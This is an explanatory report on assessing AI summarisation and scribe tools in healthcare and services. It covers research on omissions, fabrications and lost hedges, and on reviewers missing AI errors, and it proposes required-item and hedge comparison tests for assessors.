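In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening in London. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the diabetes diagnosis came from an entry in his medical record marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by Anima Health, summarises documents arriving at a doctor's practice and suggests codes for the patient's record.

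The entry dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention the tonsillitis. It described chest pain and probable heart disease, along with Type 2 diabetes and doses of medicines he wasn't taking. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". That looks like placeholder text, so the software may have given the model a sample letter, or no readable letter at all. The input coverage test would show whether either happened.

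Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser at the practice had spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but was then distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble called this a one-off human error and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it. In this case, the review caught the mistake, but the uncorrected version was still saved. Another NHS worker thought such slips "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

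An assessor should therefore sample the saved records. In a seeded-error test, an error counts as caught only if the saved record is correct. The assessor can also ask who did the summarising. According to Nolan, tools in Annie's class of medical device need a clinician to review their output, but practices often give summarising to administrative staff.

The false diabetes diagnosis came to light because it triggered an appointment and a nurse then questioned it. A missing allergy would not have prompted an appointment or a question. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the example of a note that omits breathlessness. The next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it, and later notes, referrals and AI summaries can repeat the omission.

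### What doctors found in 450 notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured fabrication and omission separately. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting notes sentence by sentence.

Two doctors examined each note. They checked each sentence of the note against the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They then marked a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

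| | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences at fault | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of those, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major faults per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row is the number of major faults divided by the 450 notes. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of each individual error. But a note was much more likely to contain a major omission than a major hallucination, because there were so many more omissions. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, since leaving out one symptom can count as three omissions if the patient mentioned it in three sentences.

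The 3.45% omission rate is also hard to interpret because the transcripts include greetings and small talk, which a good note should drop. If only a fifth of the sentences contained clinical information, the omission rate among those would be about 17%.

Changes to the prompt moved the major errors a great deal. Each figure below covers 25 notes.

| Change | Fabrications | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
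| Rewritten template and more detailed style rules | 4 → 1 (major) | 24 → 10 |
| Model extracts a list of facts before writing | 4 → 25 (major) | 24 → 47 |
| Clearer rules for notes written into set fields | 4 → 3 (all) | 61 → 0 |

The original prompt in the first row included a warning to the model that every decision was "life or death". The better version replaced the warning with a list of what to include: whether the patient had drug allergies, the dose and frequency of each medicine, and the symptoms the patient had denied. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear which instruction helped most.

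The second row shows that listing the facts first made this model much worse at writing notes. This is surprising because, in the experiment by Fox and colleagues, the same step had helped AI judges find omissions. An organisation that adds a step to its tool has to test the tool again, even if the step looks sensible.

The 25 notes had no major omissions, which is encouraging, but a sample that small can't rule out major omissions in 10% of notes. The researchers also compared prompts on the same transcripts, so the best prompt may suit those consultations better than new ones. They used one model, an older version of GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose note-writing product supplied the first prompts.

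In one experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. A supplier that reports only hallucinations would be comparing its tool with clinicians on the measure that favors the tool.

### Severe harm from missing advice

Doctors also ask AI models what to do next, and an answer can leave out something the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A model's failure to recommend an action with a score of 7 or more counted as an omission. "Omission" has a broader meaning here than it does for notes, because the missing action may not appear anywhere in the source.

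In the 2026 revision of the study, the researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

The grading explains some of this, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. But an omission counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way, so trivial gaps don't explain the result. The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not how often patients were injured.

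Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested did better. In a randomised study, 101 doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but even with the model they scored below several AI systems working alone. They also left out many of the model's appropriate suggestions, so an assessor who finds a gap in a treatment plan can't assume that the model caused it.

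### Scribes and discharge summaries in 2026

Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Doctors have good reasons to want them. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, though the studies varied widely and were mostly of low quality. It also cites a multisite study that found modest time savings. A clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit when using a scribe, and its doctors made more eye contact with patients. But the scribe once transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as the Dutch word for plant care.

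*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on real visits at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
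|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Leaving out a supplement was rated 1. Leaving out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication was rated 4, and leaving out a CT scan the doctor had discussed was rated 5. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. At that rate, the full 7,545 would include about 400 such drafts, although the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than asked.

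The true omission rate may well be higher than 18%, because doctors checked the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Asgari and colleagues' annotators had the transcript.

Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes, of which doctors left 14.9% unchanged. Doctors may have read these notes and found nothing to fix, since 68% of the drafts that doctors rated had no faults. The differences between doctors are more useful to an assessor. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, so the first doctor's notes would be a good place to start sampling.

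AI scribes wrote worse notes than clinicians in a study led by the Veterans Health Administration. NEJM Clinician reports that 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who wrote them. The AI notes scored especially low on thoroughness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The Hospitalist reports that notes for a patient with back pain averaged 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes. Some recordings included background noise, speakers wearing masks or accented speech, which also occur in real clinics.

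Hospital discharge summaries inform the next doctor of what happened and what still has to be done. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 AI summaries with the ones doctors had written for the same patients at a Dutch hospital. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%.

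The total scores matched because the AI summaries lost points for completeness and gained them back for being concise. They averaged 124 words, against 204 for the doctors' summaries. Twenty of the AI summaries did very badly on completeness, including nine that lacked the management plan and five that lacked medication details. The reviewers didn't have the patients' full records, so they could easily have missed anything absent from both versions. Mehri and colleagues tested unedited output from GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas doctors have to review and edit the text in the hospital's live system.

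### Why one accuracy figure hides omissions

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe recorded simulated medication histories with 98% accuracy, getting 46 of 2,160 details wrong. In one of these errors, it recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies. The accuracy figure gives this error the same weight as a wrong digit in a date of birth.

Scores that account for severity can still hide an omission. Taylor and colleagues scored each draft out of 4, deducting up to one point for each of four kinds of error, depending on severity. A draft whose only error was an omission of the highest severity would score 3. Their count of 11 drafts that scored below 3 would not include such a draft.

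The deeper trouble is the denominator. Accuracy usually means

true statements ÷ statements in the note

and a missing fact isn't a statement in the note. The summary of the boiler email that left out the son's asthma would score 100%. Deleting a sentence that might be wrong can even raise the score.

Dividing by everything in the source doesn't solve this, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Suppose a consultation contains 100 facts and the next clinician needs ten of them. A note that drops one needed fact and 60 others has kept 39% of the source, and a note that drops 61 facts nobody needs has kept the same share. The right denominator is what the source contained *and* the next clinician needs:

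needed items present ÷ needed items in the source

The source here means the full record, not a version that the software cut short, as with the veterans' contracts.

### The required-item test

As with the tenant's email, the list of what matters has to come before anyone opens the summary. The assessor can run the test in five steps:

1. Choose a sample of cases and obtain the full source for each.
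2. Ask two experts to read the source separately and list the items that must survive, such as allergies, dose changes, pending results and warning signs. One of them should be the kind of clinician who will receive the document.
3. Have them agree on a single list, and rate how badly the patient could be hurt if each item were missing.
4. Define what counts as present. For a dose change, that might be the drug and the new dose.
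5. Only then open the summary and mark each item.

The assessor could use the weights from Wu and colleagues, who count a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. The score is the total weight of the items present divided by the total weight of all the items required.

Take a woman of 74 who goes home after pneumonia. On the ward, amoxicillin made her face swell, so doctors switched her to clarithromycin. That drug strengthens the effect of warfarin, which she takes to prevent clots, so they also cut her warfarin dose. The AI summary for her GP reads:

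> The patient was admitted with pneumonia and improved on clarithromycin. Facial swelling after amoxicillin was recorded as a penicillin allergy. Ramipril was stopped because of reduced kidney function, and warfarin was continued. The patient should have a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks and return if fever or breathlessness comes back. Breathing exercises and flu vaccination were advised.

Every statement is true. The experts' list has ten items.

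| Required item | Weight | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | 24 | Yes |
| Warfarin cut from 5 mg to 3 mg | 24 | No |
| Warfarin blood test due in three days | 24 | No |
| Diagnosis of pneumonia | 8 | Yes |
| Ramipril stopped, with the reason | 8 | Yes |
| Sputum culture result still pending | 8 | No |
| Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks | 8 | Yes |
| Warning signs | 8 | Yes |
| Breathing exercises | 1 | Yes |
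| Flu vaccination | 1 | Yes |

- accuracy of the statements: 100%
- required items present: 7 ÷ 10 = 70%
- weighted score: 58 ÷ 114 = 51%

The GP would probably renew the old warfarin dose, and without the blood test nobody would notice the mistake until she bled. A second summary that left out only the X-ray, the exercises and the vaccination would also contain seven items, but its weighted score would be 104 ÷ 114, or 91%.

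"Warfarin continued" shows why the fourth step matters. Wu and colleagues give half credit for a partly correct action, which would raise the score here to 61%. But the GP needed to be warned about the old dose, so it seems better to give no credit.

The weights are also a judgement. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because they gave a stable ranking of models, which doesn't prove that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first summary would score 62% and the second 81%. The second would still rank higher, but the first would now meet a 60% pass mark that it missed under the original weights. An assessor should set the weights and the pass mark before scoring, and publish the unweighted figure as well.

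An average over many patients can also hide a severe omission. If a tool omits one patient's allergy but writes 49 perfect summaries, its average score will still be excellent. The assessor should therefore also report how many summaries had at least one severe omission, and describe each one.

Results by type of item are often more useful for fixing the tool than an overall result. If 20 patients in a sample had a dose change and the summaries recorded only 13 of the new doses (65%), adding an instruction about doses to the prompt may help. Rare items need deliberate sampling. If one patient in ten has a drug allergy, a random sample of 50 will include only about five patients with allergies, so the assessor should add more.

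Scoring both the draft and the saved record shows what the reviewer added. If the GP's copy of the warfarin summary scored 51%, the same as the draft, the doctor who signed it had added none of the missing information. The test won't detect fabrications such as the London patient's diabetes. To find those, the assessor still has to trace the document's statements back to the source.

### Safety cases and hazard logs

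Published research rarely settles whether a tool is safe in a particular hospital. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. In England, an assessor can ask for documents that are supposed to contain such an analysis.

In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that use it. Under both, a clinical safety officer oversees the safety work. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. A hazard log lists the ways the product could harm patients, with the risk and safeguards for each. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's log to track every hazard from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control.

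NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to complete a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework under DCB0160. They should get the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report and ask for evidence on errors and omissions. They should also audit clinical notes once the tool is in use, and collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

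| Request | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Supplier's safety case report | An omission rate with its denominator, and any safeguards the supplier leaves to the user |
| Organisation's own safety case | A named safety officer, and a date before the tool went live |
| Hazard log, with earlier versions | A separate entry for missing information, and changes after incidents |
| Note audits | Comparison with the recording or transcript |
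| Incident reports | Errors that reached the saved record |

The hazard log is probably the best place to start, because its earlier versions show what the organisation knew and when. At the London practice, an assessor would check whether anyone had listed "reviewer saves the uncorrected version" as a hazard, and whether the log changed after the patient complained. A good entry for the warfarin case would read roughly like this:

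- **Hazard:** discharge summary omits a changed dose
- **Possible harm:** GP prescribes the old dose and the patient bleeds
- **Safeguard:** prompt requires every dose change, and a pharmacist compares the summary with the drug chart
- **Evidence:** required-item results for dose changes, repeated after each update
- **Owner and next review:** a named person and a date

An entry that reads only "AI may make mistakes; clinician to review" gives the assessor nothing to test, and clinicians often miss errors in drafts.

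Hazard logs usually rate risk by combining how likely a hazard is with how bad the result would be. On the scale Asgari and colleagues used, an error in 5% of notes has a "low" likelihood, but in a pilot the size of the one at Davis, that would be about 377 notes in two months. The assessor should ask for the expected number of affected patients alongside the likelihood label.

Having these documents doesn't prove that anyone checked them. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The current versions of the two standards date from 2018, and health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, focus groups in 2025 found that the standards lacked rules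 on AI and adequate arrangements for enforcement. Future versions will probably carry a stricter duty.

Before starting a required-item test, the assessor should find out how long the scribe keeps its recordings and transcripts, as NHS England also tells buyers to do. If the system deletes them when the doctor signs the note, the organisation will have to arrange to keep a sample, with a proper legal basis for doing so. Without that sample, the experts would have to list the required items from the note itself.

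## Experiments on summaries that overstate their sources

A summary can contain everything its reader needs and still mislead by presenting doubtful claims as settled. This happened when the engineer's guess about the boiler was reported as a failed valve, and when a police estimate of Dutch officer numbers was reported as fact. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often language models do this. An assessor could adapt their methods into a test that requires only the source and the output.

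### How doubt disappears

The words that limit a claim are easy to cut, because the sentence still makes sense without them.

| What changes | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge disappears | The damp may come from a leaking gutter. | The damp comes from a leaking gutter. |
| A finding about one group becomes general | New fans reduced mould in 30 ground-floor flats. | New fans reduced mould in the association's flats. |
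| A past result becomes a present truth | The lift passed its safety check in March. | The lift is safe. |
| An allegation becomes an event | A neighbour says the tenant blocked the vent. | The tenant blocked the vent. |

Any of these summaries might be true, and none gives the reader a reason to open the source.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, questioned three AI tools about up to 300 documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok and found that the tools presented opinions as facts. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported claim, though only one researcher judged them. Such claims appeared in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, which cites its sources, and in 10 of 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini combined.

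Summaries may be especially likely to drop spoken doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. If this holds for other speech, a summary is more likely to lose the doubt in an asylum applicant's "I think it was 2021" than in a consultant's "the data suggest".

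### 4,900 summaries of scientific texts

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether AI summaries of research make broader claims than the original texts. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts and 600 on 100 full medical articles. They classed a text as "generalised" if its account of the results contained at least one of the following:

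- a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to act

They then checked whether the summaries generalised more often than the originals did. In one abstract, researchers reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

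Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the AI summaries as in the abstracts. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 went beyond the abstracts in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while summaries from the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries with summaries that experts had written of the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If 20% of the expert summaries were generalised, for example, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of the AI summaries, or nearly three times as many.

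News reports can overstate their sources too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with experts covered only the 600 article summaries, and Llama wrote none of them.

Most surprisingly, when Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90). For DeepSeek, the rate of overgeneralisation rose from 26% to 67%, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 11% to 4%. The researchers compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. If the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, that could also explain the increase, because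 one broad claim anywhere in a summary was enough to class it as generalised.

The coding was also strict. It counted "surgery was associated with less cancer" as restricted and "surgery is associated with less cancer" as generalised, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claim was justified. Many of these changes would never affect a decision. But it's risky to assume that readers will supply the missing limits. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such unquantified claims differently.

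### Do newer models keep the hedges?

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain. The table shows the results for scientific findings rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*.

| Model | Rewrites with changed certainty | Rewrites that sounded more certain |
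|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |

The larger Claude model did better than the smaller one. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as its smallest version, but it mostly made findings sound less certain. News style explains some of these changes, since journalists also drop hedges. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of the human-written news versions of the same findings, although the journalists worked under different conditions. Rates were also much lower when the models worked on whole documents, at 15% to 25% of claims from academic abstracts and 2% to 5% from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues haven't yet validated the whole-document measure against human judgements.

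Results for clinical summaries are less encouraging. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used software to mark 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three models summarise the documents. When a condition survived into the summary, the models kept its original level of certainty only 43% to 46% of the time and made the statement definite 38% to 42% of the time. About a third of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so these figures cover more than hedges. Human reviewers found 82% of a sample of the software's markings correct.

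Specific instructions helped in both studies. When Du and colleagues told the models to preserve hedged statements and add nothing, the share of hedged statements kept rose to between 56% and 63%. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64% to 42%. An instruction to keep every hedge may work better than one to avoid inaccuracies because it names what to keep, but the models also differed from those Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

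After the added instructions, about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source. Increases and decreases in certainty were about equally common, so an assessor who averaged them would have found no bias.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything, while two smaller models made 2 and 7 such errors. Finding no errors in 75 answers is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

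### Confidence that matches accuracy

Some tools attach a confidence figure to each answer. The figure is useful only if it matches accuracy, meaning that about 45 of 50 answers marked 90% are right. An assessor can check this by grouping past answers by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 and a right one adds 0.01, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the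 one human tester, but five models did worse than the guesser.

Good results on short questions may not carry over to long files. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. The models got 83% to 89% right when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The format required an answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would otherwise have declined to give one.

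Models have become much better at answering from memory without guessing wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining. The best score is now 67, from Claude Fable 5.2, up from 33 in an earlier edition with easier questions. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't get the right answer, it is therefore more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. An organisation that needs a tool to decline when it can't answer correctly should look at this rate as well as the overall ranking.

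### The hedge comparison test

None of these rates tells an assessor how a particular tool handles a particular organisation's documents. The hedge comparison test measures that directly:

1. Read the source and mark every qualified statement, meaning one limited by doubt, scope, date, condition or attribution.
2. Find the counterpart of each statement in the output. If there isn't one, record an omission.
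3. Score each qualification as kept, weakened, removed or reversed.

Suppose a fire inspector sends the housing association this report on a block of 80 flats:

> The cladding on the north wall may be combustible.
> The fire doors closed properly in the 12 flats I visited.
> The alarm passed its test in March.
> Battery charging might have caused the scorch marks in the hallway.
> A resident says someone wedged the stairwell door open overnight.
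> I could not confirm that the smoke vents open.

The AI summary for the building manager reads:

> The north cladding may be combustible. The fire doors close properly, and the alarm passed its test in March. Battery charging probably caused the scorch marks in the hallway. Someone wedged the stairwell door open overnight. The inspector confirmed that the smoke vents open.

| Statement | What happened to the qualification | Score |
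|---|---|---|
| Cladding | "May be" is still there | Kept |
| Fire doors | 12 flats became the whole building | Removed |
| Alarm | The date is still there | Kept |
| Scorch marks | "Might have" became "probably" | Weakened |
| Stairwell door | The resident's claim became an event | Removed |
| Smoke vents | "Could not confirm" became "confirmed" | Reversed |

The summary kept two of the six qualifications, or 33%. The manager would probably not send anyone to check the smoke vents or the doors of the other 68 flats. The reversed statement deserves its own finding, whatever the percentage.

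Six statements are too few to judge a tool. If 60% of 100 statements from a random sample of reports were kept, that figure would be accurate to within roughly ten percentage points.

Du and colleagues used only the statements kept in the summary as the denominator. By that measure, a summary containing only the sentence about cladding would score 100%, so the assessor should also report the share of all six statements, which is 17%.

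Two people should mark and score separately, using written rules. Belem and colleagues asked untrained volunteers which of two texts sounded more certain, and their agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders in Peters and Chin-Yee's study followed explicit criteria, and their agreement with an independent check was at least 0.79. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six ready-made questions about certainty, such as whether the summary presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

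The assessor should also score some statements that are unqualified in the source, since a model can add doubt as well as remove it. For example, changing "the alarm passed its test" to "the alarm may have passed its test" would send an engineer out unnecessarily.

The test can't show whether the source was right, so a faithful summary of an overconfident report will get full marks. It also misses errors that don't involve qualifications, such as the altered quantities, reversed causes and reordered events that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists among the subtle distortions that remain. The assessor has to mark up the full report, even if the tool received only part of it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model rated the same result as stronger in some fields when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion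 section.

### Unanswerable questions and repeated runs

If staff can ask the tool questions, the assessor can ask it some that the source doesn't answer. For the fire report, these might be "What did the laboratory find in the cladding?" and "Who wedged the door open?" The tool passes if it replies that the answer isn't in the report. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a reply as declining to answer if it expresses strong uncertainty or points out the problem with the question, but not if it gives a direct answer without a caveat. The assessor should mix in questions that the report does answer, because otherwise a tool that always declined would get a perfect score.

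A model may fail this check even when its reasoning points to the right response. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often showed signs of recognising that a question had no answer but answered it anyway.

Passing doesn't prove that the tool's summaries are safe. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a statement was, it was right 78% of the time, but its ordinary summaries preserved the level of certainty only 46% of the time. Similarly, a tool might decline to say who wedged the door when asked, but still write in its summary that someone did.

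In the repeat-run check, the assessor runs the same report through the tool ten times and lists the claims in each summary. If the smoke vents are described as opening in six summaries and as unconfirmed in four, the manager's decision depends on which summary the tool happened to produce. The assessor should count such contradictions separately from claims that are missing from some summaries, which are less worrying because the model may just have included different details.

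Repeated summaries can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, ten summaries of the same source might all say that the fire doors close properly because the tool left out the same qualification each time. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant change in overgeneralisation when they retested models on the same texts.

Developers often make a tool more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, but this may not reduce overstatement. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the lowest temperature cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common, mostly towards greater certainty. The assessor should test the tool at the temperature the organisation uses.

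Repeated runs also don't show what happens when one summary feeds into another. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology findings and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output. After one round, 20% of the findings sounded more certain than the original, and after five, 40% did. When a decision relies on several AI steps in sequence, the assessor should compare the last output with the original source.

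### Keeping a summary short

Readers want short, clear summaries, and repeated "may" and "might" are tiring to read. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what you think summaries are for. Someone deciding which papers to read probably loses nothing when "was associated" becomes "is associated". Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until it changes the meaning. When a summary informs a consequential decision, an omission matters if the missing words could have changed what the reader did.

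Brevity doesn't seem to be the main reason summaries overstate their sources. The experts who wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch* also condensed whole articles, but their summaries weren't significantly more generalised than the originals. Belem and colleagues found that differences in length didn't fully explain the changes in certainty. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short AI summaries can also be harder to read than the abstract.

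*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), an experiment with invented workplace facts, has its advice in the title. A model can state the doubt once, plainly, and group the items it applies to:

Two findings are confirmed: the alarm passed in March, and the fire doors closed in the 12 flats visited. It is unconfirmed whether the north cladding is combustible, whether the smoke vents open, and whether battery charging caused the scorch marks. A resident's report of a wedged stairwell door is also unconfirmed.

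This version has 41 words, against 43 in the faulty summary, and keeps all six limits. The manager can also see from it what to check next. However, everything under "unconfirmed" looks equally doubtful. If the inspector thought the cladding was probably combustible and the battery theory was unlikely, the summary would need a few more words to show that difference.

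## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Many of the people who approved faulty output in the earlier cases lacked the source, the time or the authority to correct it. Reviewers who have all three may still miss errors. Asking them whether the output influenced them, as the Home Office did in its asylum pilots, can't establish whether they do. Researchers instead plant errors in the output and see how people respond.

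In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors patient messages with AI-drafted replies, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent many of the faulty drafts without editing them.

### Trained doctors, caseworkers and members of the public

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their trial, which they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

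Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average over six patients, and the second group received flawed recommendations for only three of them. If the correct recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the gap for those three patients averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

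The trial measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not how many errors they noticed. Every group had AI and training, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI or whether the course helped.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment outside medicine. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles to answer 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US benefit for low-income households. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to control how often the chatbot was right.

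| Chatbot suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | about 57% |
| 96–100% correct | about 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, which were those that caseworkers without a chatbot did best on. That comparison used only four easy questions, so the exact figure is uncertain. Because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, the experiment shows how far people trust a machine over their own knowledge rather than how they check a document.

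The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an ordinary review because participants could see the source. The researchers showed 2,784 members of the US public tables from company reports, along with emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Many review screens are built the same way, with one click to approve and a form to fill in for a correction.

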